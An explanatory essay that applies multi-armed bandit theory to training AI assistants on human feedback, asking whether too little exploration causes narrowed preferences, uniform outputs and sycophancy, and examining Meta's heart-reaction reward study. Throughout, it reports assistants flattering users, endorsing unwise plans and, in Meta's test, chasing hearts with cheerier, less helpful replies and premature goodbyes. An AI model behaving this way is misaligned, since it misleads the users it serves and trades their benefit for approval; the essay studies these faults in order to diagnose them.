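# Does too little exploration narrow what AI assistants learn from user feedback?

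## Bandit problems, user feedback and three kinds of narrowing

The multi-armed bandit is a problem in statistics and machine learning in which a learner chooses repeatedly among several options while still finding out how good each one is. Companies that run AI assistants face a similar problem. They show people responses, collect ratings or comparisons, and train the assistant to give more of what people seemed to like, but they get feedback only on the responses they showed. Bandit theory predicts that a learner can settle on a mediocre option if it stops trying the alternatives. Assistants have some known faults that look similar, such as missing preferences that many users hold, giving everyone much the same answer, and agreeing with users who are wrong. Too little exploration may cause these faults, or they may come from some other part of training. To tell which, we need to know how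 the bandit model works in detail and how closely the training of assistants resembles it.

### The bandit problem

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as one of its running examples. The site shows each visitor one headline, and the visitor either clicks on it or does not. The operator wants as many clicks as possible over all visitors. Each headline is an *arm*, a term that comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out differently. The *reward* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In the basic model, each headline has a fixed probability of being clicked, which the operator can estimate only by showing it. The operator does not learn how the same visitor would have reacted to the other headlines.

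Showing a headline to learn about it is *exploration*, and showing the one that looks best so far is *exploitation*. The operator needs both, but a visitor who is shown a doubtful headline doesn't see the current favourite. A *greedy* learner only exploits, so if it underrates an arm, it may never correct that estimate.

*Regret* measures how well a learner handles this trade-off. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a. Then

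regret after T rounds = T × μ(best arm) − the sum of μ(a) over the T arms chosen.

If the best headline draws clicks from 5% of visitors, and a site shows 10,000 visitors a headline that draws 4%, the regret is 100 clicks. Regret measures only the loss in the chosen reward, here clicks. Slivkins describes the reward metric in a real application as a convenient proxy for some longer-term aim, such as revenue or customer satisfaction. If the most-clicked headline is misleading, the site can show it to everyone with zero regret, and further exploration would only confirm the choice.

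Modeling assistants requires two variants of the basic model. The first is the *contextual bandit*, in which the learner observes something before it chooses, such as the visitor's location or the time of day, and the best arm depends on what it observes. The learner therefore looks for a good *policy*, a rule that assigns arms to contexts, rather than a single good arm. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a prompt.

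In a *dueling bandit* the learner picks two arms and observes only which one wins. This suits cases where people cannot easily score an option but can say which of two they prefer. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, point out that the best arm is less obvious in this setting because preferences can be circular, with A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Regret also has to account for both arms, since both may be poor. It is usually defined as the average of their shortfalls, where an arm's shortfall is the probability that the best arm beats it, minus one half. This regret is zero when the learner compares the best arm with itself, but the learner gains no information from that comparison.

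### Training on feedback as a bandit problem

The standard way to train an assistant on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then collect judgements of its responses and fit a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a response. Finally, they let the assistant generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. RLHF is now one part of training recipes with many more stages.

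When the judgements are comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y) and sets

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of about 0.4 means the higher-scoring response wins 60% of the time. Using a single score for each response assumes that preferences aren't circular.

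In the third step, the assistant's response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward applies to the whole response rather than to each word. Lambert remarks that the literature sometimes calls this single-step structure a bandit problem.

| Bandit term | News site | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What the site can observe about the visitor | The prompt, and anything the system knows about the user |
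| Arm | A headline | A whole response, or a style of response such as candid or agreeable |
| Reward | A click | A rating, or a win in a comparison |
| Policy | The rule for choosing headlines | The probability of each response to a prompt |

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works out the dueling version of the bandit problem, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. A thumbs-up on a single response fits the ordinary contextual bandit better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for instance, the main reward signal is a "Love" reaction that users can attach to a response. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes methods in which each arm is a comparison that developers could send to an annotator, rather than a response, and the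 problem is how to spend a limited annotation budget.

Exploration does much less harm when an assistant learns from paid annotators than when it learns while serving the public, two settings that Liu and colleagues distinguish. Members of the public receive whatever responses the system tries out, so regret counts at every round. When ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two responses, for example, both have to be decent. Annotators can judge bad responses without harm, so all that counts is how few comparisons the learner needs to reach a good policy.

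RLHF has a far larger set of possible responses than any row of slot machines, but its more important difference from a bandit problem is in the feedback. A bandit learner receives a real reward each time it acts. In RLHF, people judge responses only in the second step, and the reward model stands in for them after that. Exploration can therefore fall short both in the candidate responses that people see and in the responses that the assistant tries out against the reward model. Only people's judgements of the candidates add new information about their preferences. As Liu and colleagues note, many pipelines collect judgements once, or repeat the process a few times with large batches, so an error in the reward model may persist through all later optimisation.

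### The reference model and the KL penalty

Developers do not simply maximise the reward model's score. The reward model is a proxy, and it is least reliable for responses unlike those it was trained on, so an assistant that chases the score freely can end up with responses that score well and that nobody likes. To prevent this, training penalises distance from a fixed *reference model*, typically the model as it stood after the first step. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, write the problem as a contextual bandit with the objective

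J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference model, and E is the average over prompts x and π's responses y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same prompts and responses. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as π more often gives responses that π₀ rarely gives.

The number η sets the *optimisation pressure*. Raising η weakens the penalty that keeps the assistant close to the reference model, until the reward dominates. Lambert calls the weight on the penalty β, so β equals 1/η, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the pressure itself.

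The policy that maximises J has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y)).

In this idealised picture, training re-weights what the reference model already does. A response that the reference model never gives stays at probability zero, whatever its reward. Among the responses it does give, η determines how strongly differences in reward shift the probabilities. Suppose that the reference model gives two responses equally often and that 60% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the optimal policy at η = 1 gives the first response 60% of the time. With the same preferences, the optimal policy at η = 10 gives it 98% of the time.

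Wu and colleagues also measure regret against the highest achievable value of J, which includes the penalty, rather than against the highest achievable reward. A policy can therefore have zero regret by this measure and still fail to produce the response people like best, because the penalty keeps it close to the reference model.

### Three faults that look alike

"Narrowing" can refer to what the learner believes about people or to what the assistant produces, and flattery is a separate matter. A single request can illustrate all three. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine users who tell an assistant that they are struggling with a loss. Some want comfort that affirms their faith, and others want a secular reply. Suppose each user adds that they have decided either to sell the family home this week or to keep it whatever it costs.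 Suppose also that both plans are financially unwise.

*Preference narrowing* means that the learner's picture of what users want omits or undervalues some of their preferences. It occurs, for example, if all the candidate responses are secular, because people's choices among them then carry no information about faith. Zhang and colleagues compare this to choosing between an apple and a banana when one really wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Preference narrowing can occur without the other two faults, since the assistant's replies may still be as varied as they were before training, some practical and some reflective, and may warn every user about the house.

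If the candidates now include both kinds of reply, and the learner correctly estimates that 60% of users prefer the secular one, an assistant under strong optimisation pressure gives the secular reply almost every time, as in the calculation above. This is *output narrowing*, in which responses become more alike regardless of what the learner knows about preferences. The minority still doesn't get the reply it wanted, even though the estimate is correct and the warning about the house is still there.

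In the last case, the learner has an accurate picture, and the assistant offers religious and secular comfort in the same proportions as before training. But it tells users who want to sell the house that selling is sensible, and users who want to keep it that keeping it is sensible, because users rate such replies highly. This is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when correction, qualification or resistance is called for. Sycophancy need not make the assistant uniform, since its advice on the house varies with what each user wants. And if users really do like to hear that they are right, the learner has not misread them.

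Both visible faults are easy to overcount. Researchers usually measure output narrowing by drawing many responses to one prompt and calculating how far apart they are in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open language model. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, the average distance fell from 0.32 before post-training to 0.12 and 0.11 in two finished versions, while the variety of wording held steady or grew. Some of this loss is welcome because it comes from eliminating wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions and 38% on a programming test. The choice of baseline also matters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial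 Hivemind?*, criticise a well-known finding of uniformity for using responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Answers to the same question are more alike than answers to unrelated questions anyway.

Measures of sycophancy risk counting mere friendliness. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a response is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the response shifts towards it, and the shift compromises accuracy, scrutiny or due correction. Warmth alone does not meet this definition, nor does agreeing with a user who is right. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower measure that suits their mathematics, which is how often a model endorses a false stance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats echoing a false claim and praising the user as separate behaviours, and examines only questions that the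 model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance is not mistaken for deference.

### The exploration account as a chain

The explanation from bandit theory is really a chain of three claims:

1. Training on feedback explores too little.
2. As a result, the learner misjudges some responses.
3. As a result, the assistant narrows or flatters.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. Training may explore enough without anyone planning it, because an assistant samples its responses from its policy, which produces some variety by default. Whether that variety is enough depends on which responses the reference model can produce and how people's judgements feed into training.

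Too little exploration does not always lead to misjudgement. The news site keeps a separate tally for every headline, but a reward model generalises, so it may correctly score a kind of reply that no annotator ever saw. The learner can also go wrong after any amount of exploration if the raters cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible one.

The step from misjudgement to the visible faults is perhaps the weakest in the argument. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when groups of people disagree, the standard RLHF objective strongly amplifies the majority's preference, even without any error about what the minority prefers. Shapira and colleagues trace the growth of sycophancy to raters who favour agreement, and more ratings of the same kind would record that bias more accurately. Exploration could still help with sycophancy if it turned up a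 tactful correction that raters liked better than flattery, but that depends on which responses exist and how people judge them, which bandit theory alone cannot settle.

Output narrowing from any cause may also lead to preference narrowing later, because an assistant whose responses have become similar will supply similar candidates for the next round of feedback. A fair test of the exploration account would therefore keep the raters and η fixed and change only the range of responses that people see. If the reward model then reflects a preference that was missing before, too little exploration was the cause. If the reward model reflects the preference but the assistant's responses still don't, the cause is the objective. If raters still choose flattery over a good correction shown beside it, the cause is the reward.

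## How a learner that stops exploring gets stuck

An example with two options shows how too little exploration can lead a learner to misjudge a response. Suppose an assistant can reply in a candid or an agreeable style, and users approve of 70% of candid replies and 60% of agreeable ones. The assistant doesn't know these rates. It tries each style once, scoring 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. From then on it is greedy, meaning it always uses the style with the higher average score.

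With probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, the candid reply scores 0 and the agreeable one scores 1. The learner then gives only agreeable replies. Their average soon falls from 1 towards 0.6, but it never reaches 0 because the first approval stays in the record. The average for candid replies stays at 0, because only another candid reply could change it and the learner never gives one. Even a million more ratings would improve only its estimate for agreeable replies. The ratings wouldn't look suspicious, since 60% of users approve of what they get. Over 10,000 replies, the regret is about 1,000 approvals.

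The learner can also get stuck on agreeable replies after other first results. In 12% of cases both first replies score 0. If the learner breaks ties at random, it keeps switching between the styles until one wins approval, then stays with that style for good. Agreeable replies win approval first 6 times out of 13, which brings the total risk to about 23.5%. If both first replies score 1, candour may still fail on its second trial and drop to an average of 1/2. There is then a one in three chance that the average for agreeable replies never falls to 1/2.

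A wide gap between the arms makes getting stuck less likely but does not rule it out. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example in which one arm succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. In at least 1% of runs, the greedy learner still fails to find the better arm.

### More data, biased learners and short bursts of exploration

Extending the trial period from one rating per style to ten does not solve the problem. The chance that all ten candid replies fail is only about six in a million, but the learner can abandon candour even if some succeed. It does so for good if candour's average after ten ratings is 1/2 or lower (a 15% chance) and the average for agreeable replies stays above 1/2 from then on (a 47% chance). These events are independent, so the learner abandons candour for good at least 7% of the time.

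Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove a general version of this argument. They model customers who read all earlier reviews, choose whichever of two products looks better, and add a review of their own. Nobody tries a doubtful product for the sake of later customers, so together the customers act as one greedy learner. Let N₀ be the number of initial reviews of each product and Δ the gap between their true success rates. The probability that no customer ever chooses the better product is at least of order

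(1/√N₀) · exp(−C · N₀ · Δ²),

where C is a constant. If Δ is smaller than about 1/√N₀, the exponential factor hardly matters, and the bound shrinks slowly: a hundred times as many initial reviews cuts it only tenfold. If Δ is much larger, the initial reviews usually identify the better product. The theorem requires success rates that are not too close to 0 or 1, and it leaves the constants unspecified, so it describes how the risk scales without giving its size. Whatever its size, the risk does not fall as more customers arrive, so expected regret grows in proportion to their number.

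Real customers may not go by the plain average, but the theorem also covers those who value a product at any number within √(w/n) of it, where n is the number of reviews and w is fixed. This range includes moderate optimism or pessimism, giving more weight to recent reviews, and some randomness in choosing. The guaranteed failure probability shrinks exponentially as w grows, but it stays above zero. Pessimism of any degree leaves the same guaranteed risk as greed. Optimism helps, and it removes the problem if w grows with the logarithm of the number of customers. Only a small, steady share of customers needs to be sufficiently optimistic, because they will try the neglected product often enough for the rest to learn from their reviews.

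A learner can get stuck even if it reasons correctly from its prior beliefs. Suppose it expects agreeable replies to succeed 60% of the time and candid ones 50%, and the true rates are drawn from the distribution it believes in. Banihashem and colleagues show that the probability it never tries candour is at least the difference between the two expectations, here 10%. A correct reasoner cannot expect its beliefs to drift in a particular direction, so its expected advantage for agreeable replies, which starts at 0.1, must still average 0.1 later. The learner switches only if this advantage falls to zero or below, so it cannot switch in every case, or the average would be zero or less. Since the advantage can never exceed 1, the learner must keep giving agreeable replies in at least a tenth of cases. This is a mistake only when candour is better, but under broad conditions on the prior that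 happens often enough for regret to grow in proportion to time.

Adding arms can make failure more likely. With one good arm and many equally mediocre ones, the lower bound on the failure probability rises with the number of mediocre arms until it reaches one half, because a lucky streak on any of them may keep the learner away from the good arm.

These customers each make one choice, but someone using an AI system to write a CV may try several approaches and keep the best result, exploring a little for their own benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether such users together explore enough. In its model, each user makes m choices in a row, sees the full history of earlier users, and plans those m choices optimally. Learning fails if the arm that looked worse at first is better by a clear margin but gets only a few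 trials. The probability of failure is still at least qᵐ, where q is a positive number that depends only on prior beliefs. For example, if users expect that arm to succeed half the time and each makes three choices, failure means that it gets at most three trials, however many users follow.

The result assumes that the two arms have independent priors of a standard kind (Beta distributions), that each attempt carries a small penalty, that users can skip attempts, and that the payoff doesn't depend on the order of successes. Some of these conditions matter. For example, if users cannot skip and care only about their best result, a user who succeeds at once has no reason to prefer either arm for the remaining attempts. Such users choose at random, so they explore by accident and the population learns. The bound qᵐ also falls quickly as m grows, and nobody knows whether the true failure probability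 falls as fast. Still, the model gives little reason to hope that users who rephrase their prompts a few times will do an assistant's exploring for it.

### The hot stove effect

In the candour example, the learner corrects the error from a lucky first result but not from an unlucky one. When the agreeable style scores 1 on its first trial, the learner overrates it, keeps using it, and so finds out that the true rate is 0.6. When candour scores 0, the learner underrates it and stops collecting the data that would show the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

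The asymmetry produces a bias even when every rating is fair. For example, many learners might each compare candour, whose true value is 0.7, with an alternative they know to be worth 0.6. After each tries one candid reply, their average estimate of candour is 0.7, which is correct. The 30% that saw a failure stop there, with an estimate of 0. The other 70% continue, and their estimates either settle near 0.7 or drop below 0.6, at which point they stop too. In the long run, the average estimate is therefore at most 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so more experience has led the learners as a group to underestimate candour.

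Denrell and March show that people and organisations can become biased against risky and new options simply by repeating what has worked, even if they don't dislike risk. Slower or less precise adaptation reduces this bias because the learner returns more often to options that did badly, but it also makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

Denrell applied the same reasoning to first impressions in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). People tend to avoid those they dislike, so a bad first impression lasts longer than a good one. A bad impression is more likely to change if circumstances keep bringing the two people together.

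Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the effect to learners that sample an option less when they think it is inferior, but don't drop it altogether. This is closer to an assistant's situation, since an assistant usually still produces a disfavoured style now and then. The strength of the effect depends on how the learner chooses and updates. In the simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, learners avoid a good but risky option mainly when their choices closely follow their current estimates, when they give recent outcomes a lot of weight, or both.

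### Rules that keep exploring

The simplest remedy is *epsilon-greedy*. In each round the learner picks an arm at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the arm with the best average. With ε = 10% and two arms, the learner gives a candid reply at least one time in twenty on average, however poorly candour did at first, so its estimate of candour recovers. But if ε stays fixed, the learner still gives an agreeable reply one time in twenty once candour is ahead, and regret keeps growing in proportion to time. Reducing ε over the rounds in proportion to t^(−1/3) brings regret down to roughly the order of t^(2/3). Slivkins points out that this schedule still ignores the results, so a hopeless arm gets as many random trials as a promising one.

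*Upper confidence bound* methods direct exploration to the arms about which the learner knows least. The standard version, UCB1, tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 log T / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has tried that arm and T is the total number of rounds. An arm can score highly because it has done well or because it has had few trials. Take the unlucky start again, with T = 1,000. After one trial each, candour scores 0 + 3.72 and the agreeable style 1 + 3.72, so the third reply is agreeable. That second trial shrinks the agreeable style's bonus to 2.63. Its total can now be at most 3.63, which is below candour's 3.72, so the fourth reply is candid whatever the user thought of the third.

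*Thompson sampling* uses randomness instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of being picked therefore equals the probability that it is the best arm, given the data so far. If the learner starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then after the unlucky start it has a one in six chance of choosing candour for the next reply. If it then gave only agreeable replies, and its estimate of their success rate settled at 0.6, it would still have a 16% chance of choosing candour each time. It would therefore try candour again soon, and a run of approvals would raise candour's chance further.

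Both UCB1 and Thompson sampling achieve regret of order log T / Δ for a given pair of arms. This is the best possible rate, apart from constant factors. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a learner that performs well on every problem of this kind must have regret that grows at least logarithmically. The learner therefore has to keep exploring indefinitely, but it explores less and less often. When T grows from a thousand rounds to a million, log T only doubles.

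Slivkins's analysis shows that, except in rare unlucky runs, UCB1 tries an arm with gap Δ at most about 8 log T / Δ² times. In the candour example, with a million replies, that limit is about 11,000 agreeable replies, which lose about 1,100 approvals. A greedy learner that gets stuck loses 100,000 approvals, and since this happens at least 18% of the time, its expected loss is at least 18,000. The advantage of careful exploration takes time to appear, however. With only a thousand replies, the same formula gives a limit of over 5,000 agreeable replies, so it guarantees nothing.

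### When greed works

A short horizon favours the greedy learner most when there are many good arms. Jedor and colleagues simulated problems in which the arms' average rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With many arms and relatively few rounds, the greedy learner had lower regret than an upper confidence bound method, which was still in its initial exploration after the greedy learner had settled on a good arm. Over long enough horizons, the upper confidence bound method had lower regret.

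Their regret bound shows why having many arms helps, provided that many of them are good. The bound includes the term T · exp(−N · ε²/2), where N is the number of arms whose average reward is within ε of the best. This term accounts for the risk that all the near-best arms do badly early on. That risk is real with one such arm but negligible with hundreds, since the learner needs only one of them to keep performing well. Banihashem and colleagues found a higher risk of failure at the opposite extreme, where there is one good arm among many mediocre ones.

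Low regret of this kind is weak evidence that the learner has accurate estimates of the other arms. A greedy learner that finds one excellent style of reply may have abandoned a dozen equally good ones, leaving its estimates of them far too low. Preference narrowing can therefore be severe without lowering average approval.

Varied contexts can also take the place of deliberate exploration. If some users ask for blunt criticism and others for encouragement, a learner that uses these requests may estimate that candour is best for the first group even while agreeable replies look best overall. It then tries both styles without deliberately exploring. Kannan and colleagues (2018) and Bastani and colleagues (2021) proved that greedy learning works well if the contexts are diverse enough and reward is a linear function of them, so that what the learner learns from one user applies to others. Jedor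 and colleagues doubt that real contexts are often so diverse, but they cite a large empirical comparison of contextual algorithms from 2018 in which the greedy one came a very close second.

These exceptions matter for assistants, which handle varied requests and have an enormous number of possible replies. Replies also share features, so a rating of one can give information about another, and the KL penalty keeps some probability on everything the reference model produces. The two-arm example therefore shows how an assistant could get stuck, but evidence from actual training is needed to establish whether this happens.

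### What to look for in an assistant

Under-exploration leaves three signatures.

**Outcomes depend on early luck.** If developers repeated the training many times with the same raters and settings, changing only the random draw of early responses and ratings, some runs would settle on candour and others on agreement. In the example, at least 18% would settle on agreement. If the reward were faulty because users approved of agreeable replies more often than candid ones, nearly every run would end with agreement. Different results between runs are not conclusive evidence of early luck, because the optimisation itself can also make runs differ. Consistent results are stronger evidence, since they count against early luck as the explanation.

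If the hot stove effect is at work, the reward model should score responses that the assistant seldom gives too low and common ones about right, whereas ordinary noise would make some scores too low and others too high. Developers can check for this by collecting fresh ratings of the rare responses and comparing them with the model's predicted scores. A response may also be rare because people really do dislike it, so rarity alone doesn't show that it is underrated.

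**Forced trials repair the error.** Forcing the assistant to give candid replies is the most direct test, because it supplies the data that the greedy learner failed to collect. After candour's unlucky start, 20 forced candid replies would lift its average above 0.6 about 77% of the time, and 100 would do so about 98% of the time. The learner would then return to candour without further forcing. If forced trials leave the assistant's behaviour unchanged, the problem is elsewhere in training.

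The repair may also be only partial. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* describes an experiment of this kind with people, who had to notice that the relative value of two options was changing. When participants saw only the outcome of the option they chose, they picked the better option 67% of the time if one option was getting worse and 44% if it was getting better, as the hot stove effect would predict. When they saw both outcomes, and so had no need to explore, they did so 64% and 52% of the time. Seeing both outcomes roughly halved the difference, so the rest must have had another cause.

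## How thumbs-up and engagement signals become a training reward

The learner in the candour example received feedback on every reply, but companies that train assistants on their users' reactions get far less. Meta's study *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how one such reaction is used to train a new version of the model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about one message in a thousand.

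### From a heart to a new model

Meta first trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response will receive a heart. Each of the million training examples contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Only 0.1% of responses receive a heart, so Meta oversampled those that did until they made up 10% of the set. It takes about 100 million messages to collect that many hearts. Oversampling inflates the predicted probabilities, but it should not change which of two responses scores higher.

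Meta then used the reward model to help train a version of Llama 3, its open language model, that already followed instructions. For each prompt the model generated four responses, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Hearts were one of three rewards, each with its own set of prompts. The other two came from a helpfulness model and a safety model, both trained on expert annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

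Before using the reward model this way, Meta checked it against later conversations. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation, since hearts are more common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Meta also checked the reward model on ten versions of the assistant that had already been tested live. Its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that version produced. However, none of the ten had been trained for hearts, so the check did not test whether the scores would still predict hearts once a model was optimised against them. The reward model was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

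### What the live test found

Meta assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Love reactions per million responses | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

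Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts. Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on this scale because only the differences between scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula directly, the aggressive version's shortfall of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time.

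The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both trained versions produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and more goodbyes, such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The aggressive version sometimes repeated these goodbyes turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish.

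The farewells came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. They probably explain little of the overall gain. If the extra farewells received hearts at that rate, they would account for only about 7% of the aggressive version's increase.

Too little exploration may have contributed to the model's habit of saying goodbye too early. People usually say goodbye when a conversation is over, so the reward model had probably seen few farewells in the middle of one, and its high scores for them were extrapolations. Meta could test this by showing users some premature farewells and retraining on their reactions. The habit should then fade unless users do respond to such farewells with hearts, in which case the problem is the choice of reward. Meta reports only one round of training, so either explanation is still possible.

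### Why hearts and retention do not show benefit

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, defined here as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase for thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for several other differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day.

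These figures still compare different people. Someone who is already enthusiastic about chatbots may both give hearts and come back, whatever the assistant says. To test whether earning more hearts makes people stay, Meta would have to compare retention between the randomly assigned versions, but it reports only their heart rates. The effect would be tiny in any case, since the aggressive version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points, which on Meta's estimate corresponds to an increase of about 0.02% in the odds of staying.

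People may also return to an assistant that does them no good. *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, looked for exchanges that risk distorting users' view of reality or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that users tend to view these potentially disempowering exchanges favourably. In one of its examples, a user sends a confrontational message exactly as the assistant drafted it and may later regret it. If the user gave the draft a heart at the time, a reward based on that feedback would count it as a success.

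### How this feedback differs from a bandit's reward

Exploration takes many more responses when users rarely react. In the candour example, about 350 ratings of each style are enough to tell 70% approval from 60% reliably, by the usual statistical standards. Telling a 0.11% rate of heart reactions from a 0.10% rate takes about 1.6 million responses in each style. If only 1% of replies are candid, the assistant has to give 160 million replies to produce that many candid ones. A reward model reduces the number needed by pooling similar responses, but its accuracy then depends on whether the responses it pools are in fact similar.

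Users who give feedback are not a random sample of all users. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, most of whom had given feedback at some point. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample was not representative of ChatGPT's users. Among the 78 respondents who had not used any feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing the features existed.

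What the assistant says also affects whether people react. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the example of users who copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoy it. They treat a positive signal as the product of two events, which for hearts gives

P(heart) = P(user likes the response) × P(user reacts, given that they like it).

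Suppose again that 70% of users like candid replies and 60% like agreeable ones. If one in a thousand satisfied users hearts a candid reply and two in a thousand heart an agreeable one, candid replies get hearts 0.07% of the time and agreeable replies 0.12%. A reward based on hearts would therefore favour the agreeable style, and trying candid replies more often would only make the 0.07% estimate more precise.

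In the same example, almost 70% of the users who gave the candid reply no heart liked it, yet Meta's labels would record them as zeros, along with the users who disliked it. Wang and colleagues try to distinguish these groups by estimating both probabilities for each response. They prove that the method is unbiased if it correctly estimates how likely each silent user is to belong to each group. This is hard to do, because a heart rate of 0.07% could mean that 70% of users liked the reply and one in a thousand of those reacted, or that 35% liked it and two in a thousand of those reacted. Their experiments also start from data sets with known ratings and hide some of them, so they do not show how well the method would work when users actually give no feedback.

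A reaction may not even concern the message it is attached to. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried several signals, including thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained on thumbs-up preferred long answers over useful questions. Thumbs-up also tended to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, best known from the GPT-4o update of April 2025. They decided against using such signals directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Trained annotators' comparisons remained the main reward, and the user signals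 only helped to select examples for an earlier stage of training.

Written replies carry more information than a tap, since a user may explain what was wrong. Still, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on such feedback improved results on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a harder benchmark.

User feedback matches the textbook problem in that people react only to the response they receive. But the textbook learner can choose the same arm again, while an assistant seldom repeats a long response word for word. Meta tested what is lost when nobody compares two responses to the same prompt. It took a public set of paired responses, discarded one from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the rest. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. In a live system, though, the missing responses are the ones the current policy seldom gives, not a random sample.

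A textbook learner updates after every reward, but the Love reward model was fixed before the assistant's training began. Training ran for about 10,000 steps, each with 128 prompts and four responses per prompt, so the reward models scored roughly five million responses that no user saw.

### Where a system chooses between options

Bandit-like choices arise when an assistant trained on user feedback samples a response, when its developers test versions against each other, and when the assistant adapts to one person. The amount of exploration differs greatly among the three.

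The variety that random sampling adds depends on the policy. If 5% of an assistant's replies are candid, about 19% of prompts will get at least one candid reply among the four responses that Meta samples for each. But only the reward model scores those samples. Of the replies that users see, still only 5% are candid.

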